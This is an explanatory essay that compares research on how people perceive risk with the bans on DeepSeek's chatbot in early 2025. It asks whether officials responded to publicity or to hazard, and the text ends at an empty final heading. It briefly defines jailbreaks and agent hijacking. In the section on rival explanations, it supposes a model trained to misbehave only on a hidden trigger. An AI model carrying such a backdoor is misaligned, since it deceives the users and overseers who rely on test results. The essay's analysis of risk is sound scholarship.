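# Do decisions about AI risk follow vivid signals or actual hazard?

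## What salience and hazard mean, and what research on risk perception found

Research on risk perception examines how people judge dangers and how closely their judgments match the harm those dangers do. Psychologists, geographers and legal scholars developed the field from the 1960s onward, mostly by studying floods, diseases, chemicals and nuclear power. They found many cases in which people worried more about a danger that was easy to notice or picture than about a deadlier one that was not. Firms, policymakers and safety researchers can attend to only some of the risks of AI systems, and it is an open question whether they choose the most harmful risks or the ones that stand out.

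In early 2025, for example, several governments barred the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from official devices. Anyone who had seen a headline knew that DeepSeek was Chinese, but finding out whether its model was easier to misuse than an American one required testing. An official who reacted to the company's nationality and an official who had studied the model's weaknesses could have signed the same order, so the order alone is not enough to show how either one reasoned. The idea that salience drives attention to AI risks is one of several competing hypotheses.

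### The terms

Salience is how readily a feature or event catches attention and comes to mind, regardless of its importance. A hazard is a property of a system or its use that can cause harm. Two well-known hazards of language models, the systems behind chatbots, are their vulnerability to jailbreaks and to agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt a user can give a model to make it answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. In agent hijacking, an outsider gets an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to follow harmful instructions hidden in the material it reads.

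Exposure is how many people or systems the hazard can reach, and how often. Risk is the harm that one should expect from a hazard, given its probability, severity and exposure. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treat the difference between hazard and risk as the most basic distinction in the analysis of dangers. In the simplest case the calculation is a product:

risk = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of the harm

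A program with a lower hazard per use can still pose a larger risk if people use it more often. Suppose one in a million uses of a popular program ends in a death, and people use it 100 million times a year. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A second program causes a death once in a thousand uses, but people use it only a thousand times a year, so its expected toll is one death a year.

With AI models, exposure depends on how people run them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. This is called self-hosting, and it keeps prompts from going to the developer. The worry that a foreign company stores what people type into a chatbot therefore applies in full to users of the company's app but hardly at all to a self-hosting firm, although both use a model of the same name.

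A base rate is how often something happens across a whole group of cases. Someone who has read ten news stories about dangerous medical advice from chatbots cannot tell whether the advice is dangerous once in ten conversations or once in ten million, because reporters do not cover the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Each of those stories may describe an AI incident, an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A response is a public action after an incident, such as a statement, recall, investigation, ban or law. Systematic risk assessment means listing the ways harm could occur and estimating each by the same method for every system being compared.

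### Judging frequency by ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut they named the availability heuristic. In one of their ten studies, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) occurs more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

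Another of the ten studies is closer to the question about AI, because Tversky and Kahneman varied salience while keeping the true count almost fixed. Subjects heard a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 subjects asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the more famous one. When other subjects wrote down every name they could remember, the famous people came to mind more easily: the average list had about 12 of them, compared with about 8 of the others.

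Tversky and Kahneman considered ease of recall a decent clue to frequency most of the time, because frequent events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It can mislead when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. In their example, a clinician wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician thinks back over suicidal patients, who are easier to remember, notes that nearly all were severely depressed, and concludes that this patient is in danger too. But the clinician needs a base rate, the share of similar patients who attempt suicide. Working it out requires remembering the depressed patients who never made an attempt, and they are easy to forget.

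Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no track record, people make up a story that leads to it and judge its likelihood by how easily the story comes to mind. They quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who had found in 1962 that flood plain managers treated the losses from recent floods as the most they needed to worry about. Vivid experience can therefore produce neglect as well as alarm, because people who reason this way don't prepare for a flood larger than any they remember. This part of their paper matters most for new technologies, but it is also the weakest, because they offered it as speculation, without an experiment, and conceded that nobody can know the true probability of a unique event.

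### What people believe about causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested how well people judge the frequency of causes of death, which can be checked against official statistics. They formed 106 pairs from 41 causes of death in the United States and asked people which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and how many times more likely. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, whom the researchers regarded as among the best-informed citizens in town.

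In a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, only 20% of the students and 23% of the League of Women Voters members picked stroke as a more common cause of death than all accidents together, although stroke killed 85% more people. The students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many. Only 26% of the students knew that smallpox vaccination killed more Americans than smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people were instead comparing how likely a person with smallpox is to die with how likely a vaccinated person is to die from the vaccine. The risk is far higher for the person with smallpox, but there were many vaccinations and no smallpox cases, and the subjects seem to have ignored those base rates.

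In a further experiment, 39 students learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the yearly toll of every other cause. The researchers also went through 184 days of the local newspaper and counted the deaths it reported from each cause. Some of the results:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper, 184 days |
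|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

The students' estimates were distorted in two ways. They overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, regardless of the type of cause. Among causes of similar frequency, they also gave higher figures for sensational ones than for what Lichtenstein and colleagues call "quiet killers". The students guessed less than half the true figure for homicide, which people often cite as a cause the public overestimates. But they underestimated suicide even more, so their estimate for homicide was higher than their estimate for suicide, although suicide killed more people.

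The number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted this second distortion better than any of the other seven characteristics the researchers measured. This correlation does not prove that newspapers caused the errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues give another explanation that fits the students well, which is that young people know few people who have died of a stroke and more who have died on the road.

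The students' estimates followed actual hazard more closely than publicity. They correlated at 0.89 with the true frequencies (on logarithmic scales) and at 0.56 with the newspaper counts. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against making too much of the 0.89 figure, because the causes ranged in frequency by a factor of nearly a million and anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than botulism will do fairly well.

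Warning people about the bias did not help. Thirty students read an explanation of how memorability and media coverage mislead, and did no better than students who had not read it. In a second attempt, the researchers asked people to improve earlier wrong answers. On average, 53.8% of those who had read the explanation moved closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% of those who had not. If officials make the same errors, telling them about the availability heuristic is unlikely to help much.

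### Dread, unfamiliarity and the case of nuclear power

Some gaps between concern and harm have causes other than misjudged frequency. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a comparison in which members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and professional risk experts ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths closely. The lay rankings did not, although laypeople could estimate annual deaths fairly well, so they evidently meant something other than annual deaths by "risk". The disagreement has lasted. In surveys summarised by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), the public rated nuclear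 power and nuclear waste as high risks, and X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as much lower ones. Most radiation experts rated nuclear power and nuclear waste lower than the public did, and X-rays and radon higher.

Slovic and his co-workers asked people to rate hazards on many qualities and found that the ratings fell into two clusters. One, which he called dread, covers lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power was rated at the high extreme on both. Dread mattered more for policy because people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

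Slovic thinks that much of this is not an error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, argue that laypeople have a richer model of risk than most technical experts do. A count of deaths leaves out whether the people in danger agreed to the risk, whether they can do anything about it, and whether someone else gets the benefits. Even if a motorist and a family living next to a waste dump faced the same chance of dying, the family could reasonably object more. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies for a committee of the National Research Council, goes further and calls the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived.

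The reply works for consent, control and fairness, which are facts about a hazard and the people it affects. Someone who fears a technology because nobody asked the people who must live with it has given a reason for the fear. The reply doesn't work for features such as a famous name or a recent headline, because having seen a technology on television last night is not yet a reason to fear it.

Slovic also defended the attention that people pay to small accidents. A train crash with many deaths may cause little wider alarm, because everyone understands how trains fail. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor may be a sign that engineers understand reactors less well than they supposed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an accident on the next trip as (accidents so far + 1) ÷ (trips so far + 2). With 100 accidents in a million trips, one more accident raises the estimate by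 about 1%. With no accidents in a thousand trips, the first accident doubles it. An accident with the same number of casualties therefore deserves far more attention when the record is short. Further coverage of the same accident adds nothing to the record unless it reports something new.

### Road deaths after September 11

People may make mistakes about risk on a questionnaire without acting on them. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, used US transport statistics to look for an effect on behaviour. If the hijackings of September 11, 2001 had frightened Americans out of flying and some drove instead, road deaths should have risen, because driving kills more people per mile. According to Science News' *9/11’s Fatal Road Toll*, miles driven rose by nearly 3% in each of the last three months of 2001, with the largest increases on rural interstate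 highways, where long-distance travellers would be expected. Gigerenzer estimated that there were 353 additional road deaths in those months, more than the number of passengers who died on the four flights.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. In *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, Sivak and Flannagan estimated 1,018 extra deaths for the same three months by projecting forward the trend from January to August 2001. A critique subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* questions the inference. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. Flying fell and road deaths rose, but the totals do not show whether the people who died on the road would otherwise have flown. Fear was also not the only reason to drive. New security checks had made flying slower, and some travellers may have driven to avoid the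 queues. The study is good evidence that behaviour changed after a very salient event and that the change probably killed people, but it is weaker evidence about why people chose to drive.

### How private reactions become public policy

Researchers have described several steps by which individual reactions add up to policy, and the first concerns who the victim is. People give more to a particular person in need than to an equivalent person or group they know only as a number, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* reviews two experiments on it. In one, which used hypothetical choices, people offered over 75% more to a sick child when they had the child's age, name and picture. In the other, which used real money, they gave 60% more. This kind of sympathy can send resources where nobody needs them. Loewenstein and Small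 recount that after September 11, although demand for blood had not increased, Americans gave so much that a large surplus went to waste.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, taught people that donors give more to identified victims than to statistical ones, then asked them for donations. The teaching reduced gifts to identified victims but did not increase gifts to statistical ones, so total giving fell. A government that learned to discount vivid incidents might likewise pay less attention to risks overall, without paying more to the neglected ones.

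The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for cases where strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments. In the first, people said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described vividly, a tenfold difference in risk did not change the amount. In the second, people said how much they would have to be paid to accept a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and they asked for about the same amount whether that chance was 1% or 100%. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) points out that people may also treat a risk as if it did not exist, even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial.

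Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how reactions to risk spread from person to person. For example, one resident of a street near a leaking waste dump might say that the dump is making children ill. A second has no information of her own and takes the first resident's word as evidence. A third has doubts but keeps quiet, so as not to seem callous. A fourth hears two convinced neighbours and no objection, and joins in. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two motives, learning from what others appear to believe and protecting one's standing with them. As more people speak up, the danger comes to mind more easily, which leads still more people to speak up. Activists can set off such a cascade on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein allow that the results are sometimes good.

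Their own example is Love Canal, a waste dump in Niagara Falls, New York, that began to leak in the late 1970s. According to Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020), officials measured the chemicals and found the leaks too small to damage anyone's health. Residents led by Lois Gibbs organised anyway, the national press arrived, the authorities moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on hazardous waste sites. Gibbs, who has written her own history of the affair, does not accept that the danger was small. If she is right, publicity forced officials to deal with a hazard they had underrated, but the sequence of events would look much the same either way.

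Kuran and Sunstein propose to insulate civil servants from sudden public demands and to create a scientific database that anyone can consult. The legal scholar Dan Kahan objects to the view of the public behind such proposals, which he calls the "irrational weigher model" in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005). In this model, ordinary people try to add up costs and benefits and get the sum wrong. Kahan argues that people judge a danger partly by what it means for the kind of society they want. Survey results from Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, fit his account. When asked whether they would agree to a new nuclear plant if their community ran short of electricity, 64% of the least egalitarian quarter of respondents said yes, compared with 35% of the most egalitarian quarter. Ease of recall does not obviously predict this split, since both groups had lived through the same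 accidents.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, conclude that handing decisions to insulated experts would cut the law off from popular values. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that worldviews shape experts' risk assessments too. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answers that these cultural differences are themselves a product of limited rationality, largely because people pick up their beliefs from those around them. The disagreement is about whether a value can justify a belief about facts. A preference for equality may be a reason to oppose a power plant, but it isn't evidence of how often the plant will leak. Kahan's objection about experts does apply to anyone who assumes that experts' attention follows hazard and only the public's follows salience.

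Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to combine the psychology and sociology of risk in one scheme. They borrowed from communications theory the idea of a signal that relay stations strengthen or weaken as they pass it on. The stations are scientists, the news media, activist groups, public agencies, opinion leaders and circles of friends. People at each station select some of the information that reaches them, interpret it (often using heuristics), attach values to it, discuss it with their peers, and then act. Their actions in turn affect house prices, insurance costs, regulation and even other technologies. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania released radioactivity that will probably kill nobody, but it ruined the reactor's operator financially and led to stricter rules and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

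Kasperson and colleagues also list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that aroused little public interest. In another of their examples, the distortion began with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical for fumigating soil and grain. The public was anxious about food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that people also took in a significant amount from the fumes of leaded gasoline. Everyone who got their information from the agency, from politicians to reporters, then heard about tainted food and water but nothing about the fumes. Salience can therefore distort even a formal risk assessment by influencing what it covers.

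Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, because they count social consequences as part of the risk. Taken strictly, this would rule out asking whether attention follows hazard, but one can accept that risk has many dimensions and still count injuries per mile. They also admit a more practical problem, which is that their framework does not yet predict which signals will grow and which will fade.

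The last step is from public concern to legislation. Political scientists call sudden, rare and harmful events "focusing events". Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) explain in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that these events can reveal harms, mobilise groups and open a window for policy change. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez did visible damage, and public anger ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to already polarised politics. (Kasperson and colleagues see an enormous impact in the same accident, but they count costs to the industry as well as policy.) Birkland (1998) adds in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that organised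 groups often work to widen or contain an issue after an event. Salience can put a problem on the agenda, but whether a law follows also depends on who already has a draft ready.

### Four tests for the AI cases, and the rival explanations

Nobody can read a motive off a ban. Some comparisons can still help to separate salience from hazard.

1. The matched-pair test compares two systems of similar hazard and different salience. If decision-makers treat the conspicuous one more harshly, that favours the salience hypothesis, and equal treatment counts against it. Good pairs are hard to find, because systems that differ in fame usually differ in other ways too.
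2. The label test keeps the system, or the description of it, the same and changes only the label, for instance the stated country of origin. Tversky and Kahneman's lists of names came close to this design. A difference in people's reactions must come from the label, though it need not be a mistake, since the country of origin also indicates which government can give the developer orders.
3. The timing test looks at what came just before a response. It may have been new evidence about the hazard, or it may have been new publicity for something specialists already knew. A single accident often supplies both, above all in a young technology.
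4. The exposure test divides harm by exposure and then asks whether attention follows the resulting rate or the raw number of memorable cases. It requires a count of uses, which companies often keep to themselves, and it is no help with harms that have not happened yet.

Suppose two models are equally hazardous on every available test, but a government bans only the more conspicuous one. Salience would explain the ban, but so might legal jurisdiction. A government can order a domestic company to hand over records, repair a fault or pay a fine. It may have no such power over a foreign company, which would leave a ban as its only option.

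Liability is a more likely explanation when firms make the decision. A company has reason to focus on harms that a court could make it pay for, even if other harms are larger. Kasperson and colleagues note that public alarm can raise the cost of lawsuits and insurance, so the liability explanation partly overlaps with salience.

Cost also matters when officials decide which risks to address first. An agency loses much less by banning an app that few of its staff use than by banning one that half of its work depends on. Officials who want to prevent the most harm per dollar may reasonably start with a small risk that is cheap to remove. Their priorities will seem wrong to an outsider who looks only at the size of the risks.

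The hardest rival explanation to assess is that a decision responds to a hazard no test can measure. A developer could have trained a model to misbehave only on a trigger that no tester has thought to try. A government could order a company to start doing something harmful next year. Good test results can't rule out either possibility, and a buyer with nothing else to go on might reasonably treat the supplier's nationality as rough evidence. But people could use the same argument to justify almost any ban, because no finding could count against it. The argument deserves more weight when officials named the hazard before the headlines appeared, and when they are as strict with other suppliers that could pose the same hazard.

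## The DeepSeek bans of early 2025

The restrictions on DeepSeek suit the timing test because both the publicity and the official decisions have exact dates. The restrictions are harder to compare with one another, because most covered only DeepSeek's app and website, while a few also covered the model's weights (its trained parameters).

### From the release of R1 to the restrictions

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of its previous model, V3, cost $5.6 million, while Western competitors typically invested hundreds of millions in theirs. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer expensive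 chips than they had thought, and on 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, nearly $589 billion. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces what governments did in the weeks around the crash.

On 24 January, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", because of "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". The Pentagon's network agency blocked the site on 28 January, after employees had been using the chatbot for about two days, and NASA followed on 31 January.

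On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to it. The Garante found that people in Italy who had already registered could still use the service, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek under the GDPR to stop processing the data of anyone in the country. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the breaches: DeepSeek offered its privacy policy only in English, gave no specific legal basis for each use of data, stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and had not answered the main questions or appointed a representative in the EU. The Garante based its findings on DeepSeek's reply,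 its privacy policy, and a check of whether the app and website were available.

On 31 January, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to add DeepSeek to an existing list of technologies prohibited on state devices and on personal devices that employees and contractors use for work. In *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025), he spoke of "data-harvesting" apps and espionage by the Chinese Communist Party but offered no evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

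Taiwan based its ban on 2019 principles covering products that endanger national cybersecurity. The principles bind government agencies, public schools and state-owned enterprises, and the ministries that oversee critical infrastructure must ensure that its operators comply. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* briefly explains that DeepSeek falls under the principles because it is a Chinese product, which raises concerns about data crossing the border and leaking.

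Australia followed on 4 February, when Stephanie Foster, secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, issued a binding security direction requiring federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from all government systems. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes Foster as having decided "after considering threat and risks analysis". The South Australian Government (2025) issued a matching ruling and named the hazards as DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the exposure of that data to a foreign government's "extrajudicial directions".

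South Korea's restrictions on DeepSeek were milder than a ban, although it is often listed among the countries that banned it. In early February, the industry ministry temporarily blocked its own employees' access. Separately, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, examined the app under the country's data protection law and recommended that DeepSeek suspend it. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. However, Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) quotes a commission official advising users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information into it.

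Josh Gottheimer, Darin LaHood and 16 other members of the U.S. House introduced a bill on 7 February. U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing the app, and any successor from DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High Flyer, from federal agencies' technology, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. According to Nikkei Asia's *Is DeepSeek next in line for a TikTok-like US ban?*, the sponsors cited as evidence a clause in the user agreement that let DeepSeek share data with China Mobile, a state-owned company. President Trump answered "No" the same day when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat.

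### Three ways to use the same model

In February 2025, people could use R1 through DeepSeek's app or website, by downloading the weights and running them on their own computers, or by paying a Western company that ran the model on its own servers. Microsoft and Amazon had already added R1 to their cloud services for business customers. The hazards that officials and their advisers named apply to some of these options much more than to others.

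| Hazard | DeepSeek's app or website | Self-hosted weights | Weights hosted by a Western company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to China | Yes | No | No, they go to the host |
| Chinese agencies can demand users' data from DeepSeek | Yes | No, DeepSeek has none | No, DeepSeek has none |
| A leak from DeepSeek's servers | Yes | No, but the user's own servers may leak | No, but the host's servers may leak |
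| Censored answers | Yes, from filters and from training | Yes, from training | Yes, from training |
| Weak refusal of harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the host adds filters |

Censorship appears in all three columns because it has two sources. In April 2025, a US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85% of responses on topics such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, through both automatic filtering and built-in biases (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). Anyone who downloads the weights avoids filters that run on DeepSeek's servers but still gets the biases the model acquired in training. They would also get any hidden fault that someone had deliberately trained into the model, though nobody had produced evidence of one.

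Most of the bans dealt with the hazards in the first three rows. The Italian order concerns DeepSeek's processing of personal data, the Korean suspension concerned its app, and Texas prohibited downloading and using apps. None of these stopped a firm from renting R1 from Microsoft. Victoria distinguished most clearly between DeepSeek's own services and the model. Its *Administrative Guideline*, which carries out the Australian direction in the state, exempts open models that an agency runs on a government system, if all the code can be inspected and the agency takes suitable precautions. Officials reacting only to a Chinese name would have had no reason to write that exemption.

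Other measures applied to DeepSeek's models, or to Chinese AI in general, regardless of where data was stored. The Navy's order covered the models however people ran them. Christakis and Raj report that Luxembourg's privacy regulator advised against installing the model files at all, although a self-hosted copy sends no prompts to DeepSeek. Senator Josh Hawley proposed on 29 January to bar the import of any AI technology from China. Such measures make sense as protection against a hidden fault in the weights or against political bias, but they go much further than needed to address stored data, the concern officials voiced most often.

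### What investigators had found

DeepSeek's privacy policy disclosed that the company kept users' data in China. This matters because of Chinese law. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, explains in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that Chinese companies must cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, without the legal process that a country under the rule of law would require. CSIS adds that DeepSeek's login page contained code linked to China Mobile, which the United States had banned over its ties to the Chinese military. The House committee went further and asserted that DeepSeek channels American users' data to the Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. The code and the law show how Chinese agencies could obtain the data, but not that any agency has done so.

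The clearest sign of poor security at DeepSeek was a database left open to anyone on the internet, which the cloud security company Wiz reported on 29 January. The exposure had nothing to do with the Chinese state. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* reports that the database held over a million lines of internal data, including users' chat histories and secret access keys, which the researchers extracted with simple database queries. A criminal or an intelligence agency could have read those chats without any legal power to demand them. The Garante issued its order on 30 January and Abbott acted on 31 January, but neither cited the leak.

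South Korea's regulator did the most detailed investigation and published its findings on 24 April. It found that between 15 January and 15 February DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning it in the privacy policy. DeepSeek had sent users' prompts and technical information about their devices to one of the Chinese companies, Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud service to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface. The regulator considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped it. DeepSeek also gave users no way to keep their prompts out of training and had no age check, although its terms excluded children under 14.

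The regulator estimated that DeepSeek might have improperly transferred data from about 1.5 million users. That number looks like the app's 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which could count a regular user up to 30 times. Wiseapp Retail, a market research firm, estimated that 1.2 million Korean smartphone users used the app in the fourth week of January alone, so the two sources differ widely on how many people were exposed. One of the more alarming findings was that DeepSeek's privacy policy said it collected the rhythm of users' keystrokes, but DeepSeek told the regulator that it had drafted that line before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data.

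The official reasons concerned privacy and security, with almost nothing about how the model behaved. The US government published its own measurements of DeepSeek's models only months later. At the time of the bans, nobody had tied a specific injury to DeepSeek. The OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns*, an entry in an automated monitor of AI news, classes both bans as responses to a plausible future harm.

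### What changed in January 2025

Officials who banned DeepSeek were responding mostly to old facts about a company that had just become conspicuous, as the salience hypothesis predicts. Chinese intelligence law and the location of DeepSeek's servers did not change in January 2025, and the privacy policy that the Garante criticised dated from 5 December 2024. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, but the bans came a month later, once the company was famous. None of the national measures in Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) predates R1.

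The timing would also fit officials responding to exposure, since the app could leak government documents only once civil servants had installed it. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the press release on the Italian order, noted that millions of people had downloaded the chatbot within days, and the Pentagon blocked it after its own staff had started using it. Headlines and downloads rose in the same week, partly because each increased the other, so the dates alone can't show which of them officials were responding to. The Navy's order, however, came three days before the stock market crash, so the crash can't have caused it.

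According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025), South Korea's regulator said that its analysis had confirmed shortcomings Korean and foreign media had already pointed out, and that it had recommended a suspension "to prevent further concerns from spreading". Publicity had guided the regulator's investigation, and calming the public was part of the aim. But the regulator also found real violations affecting a large number of people, so salience and hazard can coincide.

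Later bans relied partly on earlier ones. When Belgium's federal government prohibited DeepSeek in September 2025, its circular called the measure preventative and referred to similar restrictions elsewhere, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system*. This resembles the cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, in which people take their neighbours' alarm as evidence. But in June Belgium had also asked government services for full lists of the AI tools they used, which would be the first step in a systematic assessment of exposure.

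### How officials treated comparable companies

Other Chinese AI developers are subject to the same intelligence law as DeepSeek. Baidu and Alibaba had both offered chatbots since 2023, but Texas put neither company on its list of prohibited technologies in January 2025. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) records that the state added them a year later, after a threat assessment by its new cybersecurity agency, along with the AI developers Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan. If the hazard was a Chinese company's duty to hand over data, it had been the same for all of them. The delay suggests that Texas dealt with DeepSeek first because it was famous, though the delay would also make sense if the other companies had few American users.

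Salience explains some details of the Texas list less well. The January 2025 order also named Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo, stock-trading apps that had received far less publicity than DeepSeek. The policy behind the order was also older than DeepSeek's fame. Texas had prohibited TikTok on state devices in 2022, and two months before the DeepSeek ban Abbott had told state agencies to sell their investments in China. DeepSeek's fame may still have determined when Texas issued the order.

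Australia had a similar history. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists a direction on TikTok in April 2023, one on foreign ownership and control of technology in July 2024, and one on the Russian security company Kaspersky 17 days after the direction on DeepSeek. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the approach "country-agnostic" in The Nightly's *Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek to be banned from Government devices*. Justin Bassi, who heads the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, disagreed. In an article reprinted as Senator Paterson's *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*, he argued that China's laws are a good reason to worry about Chinese applications in particular. Both wanted the ban, but Bassi's account of it is more convincing, because a direction that rests on a foreign government's power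 to demand data has to take the country into account.

In early February 2025, India's finance ministry asked employees not to use AI tools for official purposes because they could compromise confidential documents. The request applied regardless of a tool's country of origin and covered both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Western Australia, by contrast, removed DeepSeek from government devices and said this position did not extend to other AI products, which it left to its general AI policy (WA Government, 2025). The Indian rule is better if the concern is confidential text being sent outside the government, but concern about what happens to the text afterwards is a reason to treat OpenAI and DeepSeek differently.

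The best comparison with an American company comes from Italy, where the same authority applied the same law to DeepSeek and OpenAI. In March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training on that data, produced inaccurate statements and did not check users' ages adequately. OpenAI cooperated and added privacy notices and a way to opt out of training, and ChatGPT was back within weeks. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

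The Garante had already blocked ChatGPT, the leading American chatbot, so it is hard to accuse it of singling out DeepSeek for being Chinese. The difference in how long the bans lasted can be explained by OpenAI accepting the Garante's jurisdiction and DeepSeek denying it. But both times the Garante acted against the chatbot that everyone was talking about, and this salience may have mattered more than where the developer was based. South Korea's regulator had looked at a wider range of companies, spending about five months in 2024 inspecting six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

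DeepSeek was more transparent than American developers in some ways and less in others. It published R1's weights, so outsiders could study the model directly, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly gave access through their own interfaces. But CSIS points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes on testing. DeepSeek was also more secretive about its users' data than about its model. A government clerk deciding whether to paste a document into the app can't tell from the published weights who will read it.

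### Overreaction or precaution

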